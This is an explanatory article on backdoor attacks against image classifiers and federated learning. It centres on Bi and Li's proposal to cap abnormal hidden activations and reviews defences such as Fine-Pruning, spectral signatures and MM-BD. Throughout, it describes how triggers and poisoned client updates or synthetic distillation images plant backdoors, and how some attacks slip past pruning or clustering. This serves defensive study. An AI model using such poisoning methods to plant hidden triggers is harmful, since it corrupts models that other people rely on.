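# Abnormal hidden activations as a shared sign of backdoors in federated learning

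## Backdoors, federated learning and hidden activations

Abnormally large hidden activations are a proposed sign that a neural network contains a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into the network and that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal. On such an input, some of the network's internal units are thought to produce values well beyond their range on ordinary inputs. Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning Against Novel and Classic Backdoor Threats*, applied this idea to federated learning, in which many parties train one model together while each keeps its own data. A backdoor can enter the shared model through participants who send poisoned updates, or through poisoned training images that a generative model made for the central server. Bi and Li argue that the model shows the same abnormal activations in both cases.

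If they are right, the server could disable a backdoor without knowing who planted it or what triggers it. They say only that backdoors "often" cause abnormally large activations, and they base this on earlier studies, not their own measurements.

### What a backdoor does

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits, and added copies of some images to its training set with a false label and one or a few bright pixels in the bottom-right corner. They checked that this corner is dark in all the ordinary images, so none of them could trigger the backdoor by accident. The network trained without these copies misread 0.5% of clean digits, and the backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher. With a single bright pixel in the corner, at least 99.91% of images received the false label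 for each of the 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one.

The bright pixels are the trigger, the pattern that sets off the backdoor. The false label is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. Two percentages describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class. The attacker wants a high ASR and an ACC that hardly changes. Ordinary testing misses such a backdoor because it uses only clean images.

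A trigger of this kind, a small patch that replaces part of the image, now goes by the name BadNet. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, write it as

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u

where x is the clean image, u holds the patch, m is a mask equal to 1 at the patch's pixels and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The patch can also be a physical object. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector that took more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs once a small sticker image was on them, and it made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note.

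### Activations, logits and margins

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Those between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and they consist of units known as neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned weights, adds a learned constant and applies a fixed function to the result. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that input. For a whole layer i,

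aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

with weights wᵢ, constants bᵢ and the fixed function φ. A very common choice for φ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a ReLU neuron dormant when its output is zero and active when it is above zero.

A ReLU neuron's output can't fall below 0, but it has no fixed upper limit and can grow as large as the neuron's weights and inputs allow. Some older activation functions, such as the sigmoid, keep every output between 0 and 1, so a neuron that uses one could never stand out by the size of its output alone.

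Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, in which neurons are grouped into channels. All neurons in a channel apply the same set of weights, called a filter, at different places in the image, so the channel maps where a particular pattern occurs and how strongly. The first layer of the digit network above has 16 channels, each a grid of 24 by 24 neurons. A channel's activation usually means a summary of its grid, such as the average or the maximum.

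Backdoors leave traces in hidden activations. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign detector that were active only when the trigger was in the image. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. Liu and colleagues found neurons of this kind in backdoored networks for face and speech recognition. This is close to what Bi and Li need, but not quite the same. If a neuron is dormant on all clean inputs, any response is outside its normal range, even if the same response would be normal in a neighboring neuron.

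After the last hidden layer, the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, usually with a constant added. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. If an image gets logits of 9 for "ship", 4 for "truck" and 2 for "bird", "ship" has a margin of 5 and "truck" has a margin of −5. The network predicts the class with a positive margin. Because logits are weighted sums of activations, a few very large activations with the right weights are enough to give the target class a very large margin, whatever the rest of the image looks like.

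### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the procedure that most later systems build on. Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current global model to the participants, or clients, that take part in the round. Each client trains its copy on its own data, often for several passes, and sends the resulting parameters (the weights and constants) back. The data never leave the client. The server then takes a weighted average,

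w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

where wₖ stands for the parameters from client k, nₖ for the number of its training examples and n for the total over the clients in the round. A client with 600 of 6,000 examples counts for a tenth. The average becomes the new global model, the server sends it out, and the next round begins.

McMahan and colleagues averaged the parameters of pairs of digit classifiers, each trained on 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but with a shared starting point it did better on the full training set than either network. Federated learning meets this condition because every client begins the round from the same global model.

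Some systems add a step on the server. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) starts with the parameter average and trains it further to imitate the clients' models as a group. The server runs a batch of unlabelled images, which can come from another dataset or a generator, through every client model and averages the logits they produce. It then adjusts the global model so that its output probabilities come closer to those of the averaged logits. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain averaging needed about 104 rounds to reach 80% accuracy, and ensemble distillation about 20.

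Bi and Li study systems with this extra step. Their server distils on synthetic images. For each dataset, the image generator DALL-E produced 10,000 images from prompts written by GPT-4. Aggregation in such a system includes both averaging and distillation, and a backdoor can enter at this stage by two routes. Compromised clients can send poisoned parameters, and a single such client may be enough, as Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. Alternatively, if the synthetic images are poisoned, distillation trains the backdoor into the global model, which the server then sends to every client.

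How the data are distributed across clients matters for the experiments. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client's examples are a random draw from one common pool. Data on real phones or in real hospitals are rarely IID, because each holds what its own users or patients produce. Researchers call such data non-IID and imitate them by splitting a dataset with a Dirichlet distribution, which draws random proportions and has one parameter that controls the skew. At a value of 100 the clients' data look alike, and lower values make it more likely that a client holds a single class. Bi and Li use 0.1, which produces a strong skew.

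Bi and Li measure accuracy (ACC) by testing each client's model on that client's own local test set and averaging the results. With ten clients and no attack, ACC on CIFAR-10 was 81.36% for IID data and, unexpectedly, higher for non-IID data, at 94.53%. The non-IID task is probably easier, because a client that sees only a few classes has fewer to confuse, so comparing defences makes sense only within one setting.

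Skewed data also make malicious clients harder to find. A method that looks for outliers may struggle to tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*). Looking for a sign of a backdoor in the global model would avoid that problem because it doesn't require comparing clients.

The number of clients varies widely. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) named the two usual settings. In cross-silo learning the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, and in cross-device learning they are phones and other personal devices. According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), a cross-silo system can have as few as two clients but more often has dozens or hundreds, while a cross-device system can have more than millions. In Bi and Li's experiments,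 the cross-silo setting has 10 clients that all take part in every round. The cross-device setting has 100 clients, far fewer than a real network of phones, and the server picks 10 of them at random each round.

### Where the activations appear

Bi and Li describe their method as constraining abnormal activations "during model aggregation on the server". Read literally, this is confusing, because averaging is arithmetic on parameters. It doesn't run any input through a network, so it produces no activations.

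The server produces activations at two later points. During distillation, it runs synthetic images through the client models and through the global model that is learning from them. After distillation, it runs synthetic images through the finished global model again, and Bi and Li's defence operates at this stage. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks and defences, separates defences that filter client updates before aggregation from those that act on the model afterwards. Bi and Li's method is in the second group, although it runs in every round.

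This distinction matters because the activations of an averaged model are not the average of the clients' activations. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a weight of 2 on some feature in one client's model and −2 in another's. On an input where the feature equals 1, the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so their average output is 1. The averaged neuron has a weight of 0 and outputs 0. A large activation in one poisoned client model may therefore shrink or vanish in the global model, so evidence about single models is not enough to establish what happens after they are averaged.

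Abnormal activations appear only when the model processes an input containing the trigger. If compromised clients planted the backdoor, the server's synthetic images normally don't contain the trigger, so the server can observe only the ordinary range of activations. It has to infer that anything far above that range is suspect.

### The argument in four premises

Bi and Li do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes down to four premises:

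1. Triggered inputs cause abnormally large activations in the hidden layers of a backdoored model. Wang and colleagues observed this in image classifiers that had learned from a single poisoned training set, with no federation involved.
2. The same holds in the global model whether the backdoor came from compromised clients or from poisoned synthetic data. Bi and Li treat the client attack as a special case of the synthetic-data attack, with a few poisoned models instead of all of them. They publish no activation measurements for either. Their support is indirect, namely that one defence lowers the ASR of both.
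3. Clean inputs do not need activations that large, so a model can lose them and still classify ordinary images correctly.
4. The server can learn the normal range without clean real data. Federated learning keeps real data away from the server, so Bi and Li use the synthetic images, some of which may carry the trigger.

Together, these points would justify an activation cap, an upper limit on each neuron's output that the server sets just above what normal inputs require. The cap would reduce the response to the trigger and leave nearly everything else unchanged.

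Each premise can fail independently of the others. No such limit would stop a backdoor that works through activations of ordinary size. If some rare but legitimate images need a very strong response, the limit would cause errors even in a model that nobody had attacked. And if the synthetic images are a poor match for the clients' real ones, the limit will be set at the wrong level, because a generated picture of a ship may not activate the same neurons as a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of one, or activate them as strongly.

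## What counts as an abnormal activation

Researchers call hidden activations abnormal for at least four reasons, and an activation cap addresses only some of them. A neuron may be inactive on clean inputs but activate on the trigger. A neuron's activation may rise above its highest value on clean inputs. Several neurons may have values that are each normal but never occur together on clean inputs. Or the activations of triggered inputs may differ as a group from those of clean inputs, even if no single input looks odd. Papers on backdoors sometimes cite evidence for one of these as evidence for the others, which it is not necessarily.

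### Four definitions

For one layer of a backdoored network, let aⱼ(x) be the activation of neuron j on a clean input x, and let Mⱼ be the highest activation of neuron j on any clean input. Let x̃ be x with the trigger added.

A dormant neuron that the trigger activates has aⱼ(x) = 0 for every clean input x and aⱼ(x̃) > 0 for a triggered input x̃. Any positive value of aⱼ(x̃) counts, however small. In practice, researchers accept an average activation close to zero on clean inputs.

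A neuron overshoots when its activation on x̃ exceeds its own highest clean value, aⱼ(x̃) > Mⱼ. A dormant neuron that becomes active is the special case Mⱼ = 0. A stricter version requires the activation to exceed the highest clean value in the whole layer, aⱼ(x̃) > maxₖ Mₖ. Most readers probably take "abnormally large" to mean the stricter version.

In an unusual combination, every neuron k stays within its bound, aₖ(x̃) ≤ Mₖ, but the full list of the layer's activations, a(x̃) = (a₁(x̃), …, aₙ(x̃)), falls outside the region that contains nearly all such lists for clean inputs. The defender has to choose the region's shape and decide what counts as "nearly all", which takes a lot of clean data when the layer has hundreds of neurons.

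A shift occurs when the activations a(x) of a group of triggered inputs have a distribution far from that of clean inputs, measured, for example, by the distance between their means relative to their spread. Suppose a neuron's clean values run from 0 to 10 with an average of 2, and the trigger sets it to 7. A single 7 is within the clean range, so it isn't evidence of a trigger, but a thousand 7s in a row would be. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) presents this shift as a general property of successful backdoors, in which the trigger changes a layer's activations in a similar direction whatever image it is on. Adding the same trigger made almost no difference to the distribution in a classifier without a backdoor.

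A federated server can estimate Mⱼ from trigger-free images alone, but it can observe a shift only in a batch that contains triggered images.

### An example with four neurons

Suppose activations of 5 are common in a layer and no clean input produces one above 6. Neuron A never exceeds 0.3 on clean inputs, and the trigger raises it to 2. Neuron B reaches 6 on clean inputs and 14 with the trigger. Neurons C and D each reach 5 on clean inputs, but one is always close to zero when the other is high. The trigger sets both to 4.

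| Neuron | Highest clean value | Value with trigger | Pruning nearly silent neurons | One threshold of 7 for the layer | Cap at the neuron's own clean maximum | Joint test of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2 | finds it | misses it | cuts it to 0.3 | does not apply |
| B | 6 | 14 | misses it | finds it | cuts it to 6 | does not apply |
| C | 5 | 4 | misses it | misses it | leaves it at 4 | finds it |
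| D | 5 | 4 | misses it | misses it | leaves it at 4 | finds it |

A defender who prunes the neurons with the lowest clean averages will remove A early and probably never get to B. A single threshold for the layer catches B, whose value of 14 is far above 7, but misses A, whose value of 2 is far below it. A separate cap for each neuron handles both. To catch C and D, the defender has to look at them together, for instance by checking the smaller of their two values, which stays near 0 on clean inputs and rises to 4 with the trigger.

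The next layer of the network may already do this. A neuron that computes ReLU(c + d − 6) from the outputs of C and D gives 0 on clean inputs, where the sum never gets much above 5, and 2 on triggered ones. So the same backdoor can be an unusual combination in one layer, where a cap would miss it, and a dormant neuron in the next, where a cap would stop it. It therefore matters which layers have caps. Bi and Li put them on the last layer of each of the four stages of their network, a ResNet-18.

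Bi and Li write of "abnormally large" activations, but their formula, min(v, z), sets a separate limit z for each neuron rather than one for the whole layer. If each limit is the neuron's maximum on clean inputs, the formula catches any activation above that maximum, including in dormant neurons, but it misses C and D. Lower limits could catch those too. Capping C and D at 3 would hold their sum to 6 and keep the next neuron at 0, but it would also weaken the signal from clean inputs that need a 5. No upper limit on a neuron would stop a trigger that works by silencing it.

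### Fine-Pruning measured dormancy

Bi and Li cite two papers for their claim about large activations. Wang and colleagues look for classes with an unusually large maximum margin, while *Fine-Pruning* is about dormancy.

Liu and colleagues reproduced three earlier backdoors for that study. In a face recognition network the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, in a speech network it was a noise pattern, and in a traffic-sign detector it was a Post-it note. In the face and speech networks, they found the dormant neurons described earlier by comparing each neuron's average activation on clean and on triggered inputs. ("Neuron" here means a whole channel of the last convolutional layer.)

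They turned this into a defence in which the defender records each neuron's average activation on clean inputs, removes neurons starting with the lowest average, and stops when accuracy has fallen too far. When the loss of accuracy was limited to about 4%, the ASR dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The ASR for traffic signs counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker, so it is harder to reduce. The ASR fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Until then, accuracy on clean inputs barely changed, which shows that these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

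None of this shows that triggered activations are large. The defence selects neurons by their low clean averages, and Liu and colleagues do not compare triggered values with the clean maximum of busier neurons or with the rest of the layer. In the example, they would have found A. They suggest that, because a ReLU has no upper limit, a backdoor could depend on how strongly a neuron fires rather than on which neurons fire, but they did not measure this. The citation is still somewhat useful to Bi and Li, because capping a dormant neuron at nearly zero has almost the same effect as removing it, but it doesn't support the words "abnormally large".

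The same paper shows that a backdoor doesn't need dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues built a second version of each attack for an attacker who controls training and expects the defender to prune. This version confined the responses to clean and triggered inputs to the same neurons. In the face network, about 84% of the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both kinds of input. Only about 3% of the neurons were active in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech network. Pruning now damaged the clean task before it weakened the backdoor. By the time it reduced the ASR for faces, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23%. For speech, pruning until the ASR fell to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the first version of the attack.

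Fine-Pruning prunes the network first and then briefly retrains it on clean data. Retraining alone left the ordinary backdoors with an attack success rate (ASR) of 43.5% for speech and 92.1% for traffic signs, because neurons that are silent on clean data hardly change when the network trains on it. With both steps, the ASR was 0% for faces, 2% for speech and 29% for traffic signs. Against an attacker who expected pruning, it was 0%, 0% and 37%. A federated server has no clean real data for retraining.

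Clean and backdoor behavior can also overlap without such an attacker. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed filters one at a time from ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor and found that removing some filters hurt both the clean task and the backdoor. By "magnitude" they mean the size of a filter's weights, not the size of its output on a particular image. Large weights can produce large outputs, but only for inputs that match them.

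Bi and Li's results suggest that dormancy is not enough to explain the backdoors they studied. They compared their caps with a federated version of pruning that removes the least active neurons. Against backdoors from poisoned synthetic images, with all clients using the same kind of network, pruning left an ASR of 63% to 85% across eight settings, while the caps left 2% to 20%. A trigger that worked through neurons that are also active on clean images would produce this result. The comparison may be unfair to pruning, though. Bi and Li allowed every defence to reduce accuracy by up to 10 points, but pruning reduced it by at most 1.9, so they might have been able to prune more neurons. Two of the eight pruning results, for IID data on CIFAR-10 with 10 and with 100 clients, are also identical to the second decimal place in both ASR and lost accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

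### Looking for groups of images

Two papers from November 2018 look for poisoned images in the training set instead of backdoor neurons in the model. Both treat a layer's activations as a single point in a high-dimensional space and examine how the points for one label are arranged.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), the defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. For each label, the defender reduces these activations to 10 numbers per example and divides the examples into two clusters. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. The same procedure on raw pixels was 58.6% accurate, so the network's training had separated the two groups. Accuracy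 was 100% for traffic signs and for film reviews poisoned with a fixed signature at the end.

Clustering always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether the split is a sign of poisoning. Clean classes tended to split in half, at worst 70 to 30, while in most poisoned classes one cluster's share of the images almost exactly matched the share that was poisoned. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, was less reliable. It was at most 0.11 in clean classes and at least 0.15 in most poisoned ones, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues got the best results by removing a cluster, retraining the network without it and checking which label the new network gave to the removed images.

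They explain the split by noting that a poisoned image still looks like what it is, so its activations resemble those of its true class. The size of the activations has little to do with this explanation. In one experiment, they plotted poisoned images of the digits 4, 5 and 6, labelled as a merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s, and found them close to ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. Such activations would be normal under the correct label. A cap on each neuron doesn't use labels, so it would probably leave them unchanged.

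Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the points for one label vary most. Let R(xᵢ) be the activations of image i in a late layer, R̄ their average over all images with that label, and v the direction of greatest variation. The outlier score of an image is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

and the defender deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains. The method works if a threshold t exists such that fewer than a share ε of the clean images lie farther than t from the average along v, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie closer. Here ε is the poisoned share of the label's images. Tran and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the squared distance between the clean and poisoned means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance of each group in every direction. For a class with 10% poisoned images,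 that means a distance of about 7.7σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with triggers as small as one pixel. In a typical run, with dogs as the target class and 10% poisoned images, the attack success rate (ASR) was 94.3% before the deletion and 0% after. Only one poisoned image remained in the training set. The weakest run they list left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place, but the retrained network's ASR was only 2%.

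Tran and colleagues also compared this score with the length (norm) of the activation vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. The lengths for poisoned and clean images differed somewhat, but their ranges overlapped too much to tell the images apart. Adding poisoned plane images to the bird class raised the length of the average vector only from 78.75 to 78.86, but it raised the largest singular value, which reflects the variation along v, from 1,194 to 1,613.

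The first pair of numbers understates how much the poisoned images differ, because most images in the mixture are clean and hold the average in place. If 500 poisoned images joined 5,000 clean ones, as in the paper's plots, a shift of 6.2 in the average means the poisoned images' own average was about 68 away from the clean one. Its length works out to about 103, against 79 for the birds. The poisoned vectors would then be about 30% longer on average, which is compatible with the overlap between individual images. Size therefore increased somewhat, but direction was the better signal.

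Later work found cases in which the groups do not separate. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that lie close to the target class in the network's representation. The defence was given the poisoned class, which had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. It flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of those were poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a related clustering method separates the groups poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues detected single-pixel triggers on that dataset, so the outcome depends on the method as well as the trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studies trigger-like patterns in networks that nobody had poisoned. Silhouette scores in that study did not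 distinguish clean sets of images from sets that included triggered ones, and many clean sets scored higher.

Both 2018 methods also need the poisoned images to be a minority within their label, but in Bi and Li's synthetic-data attack they are the majority. The server has 1,000 synthetic images for each CIFAR-10 class. The attacker puts the trigger on 20% of the images in each of the nine non-target classes and labels them as the target class, which then has 1,800 poisoned images and 1,000 correctly labeled ones. A defender who deletes the smaller cluster would delete the correctly labeled images.

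### Looking at single neurons again

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019; a different team from that of *Fine-Pruning*) tests hidden neurons without needing a triggered input. It sets a neuron to a range of values and measures how the output changes. If the neuron strongly raises the score of one class whatever the input, the method treats it as suspect and tries to reconstruct a trigger for it. With one clean input per class, it identified backdoored models in over 90% of cases in most of the tests.

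This method shows what would happen if a neuron took a high value, which is different from measuring an abnormal activation. An input that produces that value may not exist, so the reconstruction step is necessary. But the method might find neurons that a cap overlooks. In the example, if it raised C alone to 10, the neuron computing ReLU(c + d − 6) would respond as if the trigger were there.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, compared the values of single neurons on 1,000 images with and without the trigger. They used pre-activations, the numbers that go into the ReLU, because the ReLU discards everything below zero. For each channel they took the maximum over the image. They call a neuron a backdoor neuron if removing it brings the network's outputs on triggered images closer to the true labels by more than a chosen amount. In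 a typical backdoor neuron, the values with and without the trigger formed two separate humps, while in the other neurons the two sets of values were nearly the same.

Zheng and colleagues model this as a mixture of two bell curves,

(1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²)

where ρ is the poisoned share of the data, μ and σ² are the mean and variance on clean images, and μ̂ and σ̂² are those on triggered images. In a backdoor neuron μ and μ̂ are far apart. The model says nothing about which is higher, and a large gap between the means does not guarantee that triggered values exceed the clean maximum. This is a shift in one neuron, and it may or may not be an overshoot.

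A defender can use two tests to look for backdoor neurons. A defender who has the poisoned training set can look for neurons whose activations form two humps, since these have lower entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) than a bell curve with the same variance. A defender who has only the model and some clean images can use the batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of each channel from training. If the training data included triggered images, the values stored for a backdoor neuron will not match those that clean images produce. Suppose that a backdoor neuron has a mean of 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, with a variance of 1 on each, and that 10% of the training images had the trigger. The stored mean is then 0.5 and the stored variance 3.25. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the clean and stored bell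 curves, is 0.28, compared with 0 for a neuron that ignores the trigger.

*UNIT* (2024) gives the clearest measurement of activation size, comparing 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In backdoored models, selected neurons had much higher activations on the triggered inputs, while in a clean model the activations for the two sets of inputs were indistinguishable. This is better evidence of overshoot than *Fine-Pruning* provides, but only for neurons selected because they were responsible for the backdoor. It doesn't show how many neurons behave this way, or whether a defender could identify them without knowing the trigger.

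### How the older methods perform now

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and reran some of the methods in more than 3,000 experiments. Spectral signatures performed poorly on CIFAR-100. Averaged over attacks and network types, the attack success rate with this defence was 41.4% when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and it rose to 63.5%, 79.6% and 95.3% at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 20%.

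The test setup, rather than the signature, probably explains part of this decline. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and 1% of its training set is also 500 images. If all poisoned images carry the same target label, they make up half of that class at a poisoning rate of 1% and about 95% of it at 20%. The theorem by Tran and colleagues requires less than half, so only the result for 0.5%, where a third of the class would be poisoned, is a fair test of it. Even there, the ASR of 41.4% is far from what Tran and colleagues reported in 2018. Abad and colleagues also kept every defence at its default settings, which they say may have made several defences look worse than they are.

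*Fine-Pruning* is still the third most common baseline in the surveyed papers, but the survey did not rerun it, activation clustering, ABS or the tests by Zheng and colleagues. The original results are still the main evidence for those methods, and over 73% of the surveyed defences were tried only on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures are also still used outside image recognition. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts them to models that process program code and reports an attack success rate of 100% for every attack it tried, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

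## Why a backdoor could enlarge activations

Bi and Li's idea that triggers cause abnormally large activations comes from *MM-BD*, in which Wang and colleagues give a reason for it. The same trigger appears in every poisoned training image, while the features of an ordinary class vary. Birds, for example, come in many species and are photographed from different angles and in different light, so a network has to rely on many cues that are each sometimes missing. The trigger also needs a stronger effect than an ordinary feature, because a triggered photograph of a ship still shows a ship. To get the label "bird", the trigger must outweigh everything in the image that counts towards "ship".

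Wang and colleagues argue that the network therefore overfits the trigger. Neurons that raise the target class's logit produce abnormally large activations (boosting), and the logits of the other classes fall (suppression). Both effects widen the target class's margin, whatever form the trigger takes. To illustrate suppression, they took a CIFAR-10 network with a single-pixel trigger and searched for the input that maximized the logit of the target class, "deer". On that input, the other logits were much lower than in a clean network after the same search, although the search did nothing to lower them. They showed this in only one backdoored network, so it is weak as a test of the argument.

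"Over-reliance" might be a more accurate term than "overfitting" here, because the network responds to the trigger more strongly than it needs to. Overfitting usually means learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones, but a backdoor carries over very well, since new images with the trigger also get the target label.

### The linear case

Wang and colleagues support the argument with a short calculation for a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. The logit of class c is w_c · x, where w_c holds the class's weights. Suppose that after training the classifier gets every training image right, clean or poisoned, with a margin of at least τ. Take a clean image x_s from a source class s. Its logit for s exceeds its logit for the target class t by at least τ:

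w_s · x_s − w_t · x_s ≥ τ

The attacker adds the trigger v to this image and labels the result t. Now t must lead s by at least τ:

w_t · (x_s + v) − w_s · (x_s + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities cancels every term that contains x_s and leaves

(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to cancel the true class's lead over the target class and then give the target class an equal lead. If the model scores "ship" 3 points above "bird" on a clean ship image, and must score "bird" 3 points above "ship" once the trigger is added, the trigger has to shift the difference by 6 points.

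One problem with this argument is that it compares t only with the source class, so on the trigger alone a third class could still have the highest logit. If the attacker poisons images from every other class, the inequality holds for each of them and this problem disappears. A more serious problem is that 2τ is only a lower bound. Ordinary classes have margins of at least τ, but their margins can be much larger. In this model, doubling every pixel value of a clean image doubles its margin, so an ordinary class can also reach 2τ if the pixel range allows it.

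The calculation also assumes that the trigger is added to the image. A patch that replaces pixels changes each image differently, so there is no single v. The same steps still show that each change must shift the difference by at least 2τ. The steps do not work for clean-label attacks, in which the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. These attacks relabel no images, so the second inequality is missing.

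The same shift in the logits can come from a few large weight differences or many small ones. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, the single-pixel trigger raises three colour values by 75/255, while a faint chessboard over the whole image raises 1,536 values by 3/255. If the weight difference is spread evenly over the values that the trigger changes, it must be at least 2.3τ per value for the single pixel but only 0.11τ for the chessboard. The chessboard can therefore move the logits just as far without any unusually large weight.

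### From logits to hidden layers

A linear classifier has no hidden activations, so the derivation cannot show that a backdoor enlarges them. In a deep network, a trigger could add 20 to the margin by raising one neuron's activation by 40, if that neuron's weight is 0.5 higher for the target class than for the runner-up. Raising the activations of 400 neurons by 0.1 each, with the same weight gap, would have the same effect, but unlike the single neuron, none of them would look abnormal.

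Real networks differ in the same way. In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) plotted the maximum activation of each channel on clean and on triggered images. The chessboard trigger raised the maxima only slightly above the clean values, while a small patch of random pixels raised them far more. Yet the margin test in *MM-BD* detected most of the CIFAR-10 networks with a chessboard backdoor. Its success is therefore evidence that backdoors distort the logits, but only indirect evidence for Bi and Li's premise about hidden activations.

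### The maximum-margin statistic

The test looks for a class that can reach an unusually large margin on any input at all. For each class c, Wang and colleagues estimate

r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

where g_c(x) is the logit of class c and x can be any image with pixel values in the permitted range. The defender needs neither clean images nor a guess about the trigger.

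The search starts from random pixels. At each step, gradient ascent computes how the margin depends on each pixel, changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the margin, and resets any out-of-range pixel to the nearest permitted value. It stops when the margin hardly changes. Because the search can get stuck at a local maximum, Wang and colleagues repeat it from 30 random starts and keep the largest margin. The resulting image need not contain the trigger or look like anything recognizable.

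They then take the largest of the K values, r_max, and fit a gamma distribution H₀ to the other K − 1. The p-value is

p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1)

H₀(r_max) is the probability that one draw from the fitted distribution is below r_max, so raising it to the power K − 1 gives the probability that K − 1 independent draws all are. The defender flags a model as backdoored if p is below 0.05, and takes the class with the largest margin as the target. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, H₀(r_max) = 0.999 gives p ≈ 0.009, which is low enough to flag the model, but 0.99 gives p ≈ 0.086, which is not. With 200 classes, even 0.999 gives only p ≈ 0.18, because the largest of many ordinary values is often extreme. On CIFAR-10, the defender has to estimate the tail of the distribution from nine numbers, which is difficult.

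Wang and colleagues showed the effect in a toy experiment with points in a plane from three classes. Each class had 500 training points, grouped into many clusters to imitate varied features. They added either 10 or 100 poisoned points with class 3 as the target and trained a network with three hidden layers. Clean accuracy was about 91% in both cases, and the ASR was 92% with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. Class 3 had an abnormally large maximum margin in both networks, and this was clearer with 100 points. The backdoor already worked well with 10 points, so the extra poison mostly made it easier to detect.

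### How well the margin reveals a backdoor

The main experiments cover four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (200 classes of small photographs) and GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs). The triggers were the chessboard, the single pixel, a patch of random pixels, a single-colour patch and a patch blended faintly into the image. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues tested each trigger with one source class and with all nine. Their results table lists 30 clean networks and 30 for each kind of attack (10 of each on TinyImageNet), but the main text mentions only ten attacks of each kind. A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target class.

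The MM-BD paper compares its method with six others that inspect a finished model. Neural Cleanse, TABOR and PT-RED try to reconstruct a trigger for each class, and TND also looks for trigger-like changes to images. ABS stimulates single neurons. META trains a second classifier on many networks with and without backdoors. The table shows the published detection rates, in percent, averaged over the kinds of attack in the main comparison.

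| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of attack) | CIFAR-100 (3) | TinyImageNet (1) | GTSRB (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 91 | 97 | 90 | 90 |
| Neural Cleanse | 69 | 74 | 80 | 60 |
| TABOR | 72 | 62 | 70 | 56 |
| ABS | 67 | 66 | 20 | 56 |
| PT-RED | 58 | 49 | 0 | 74 |
| META | 54 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| TND | 33 | 23 | 30 | 15 |

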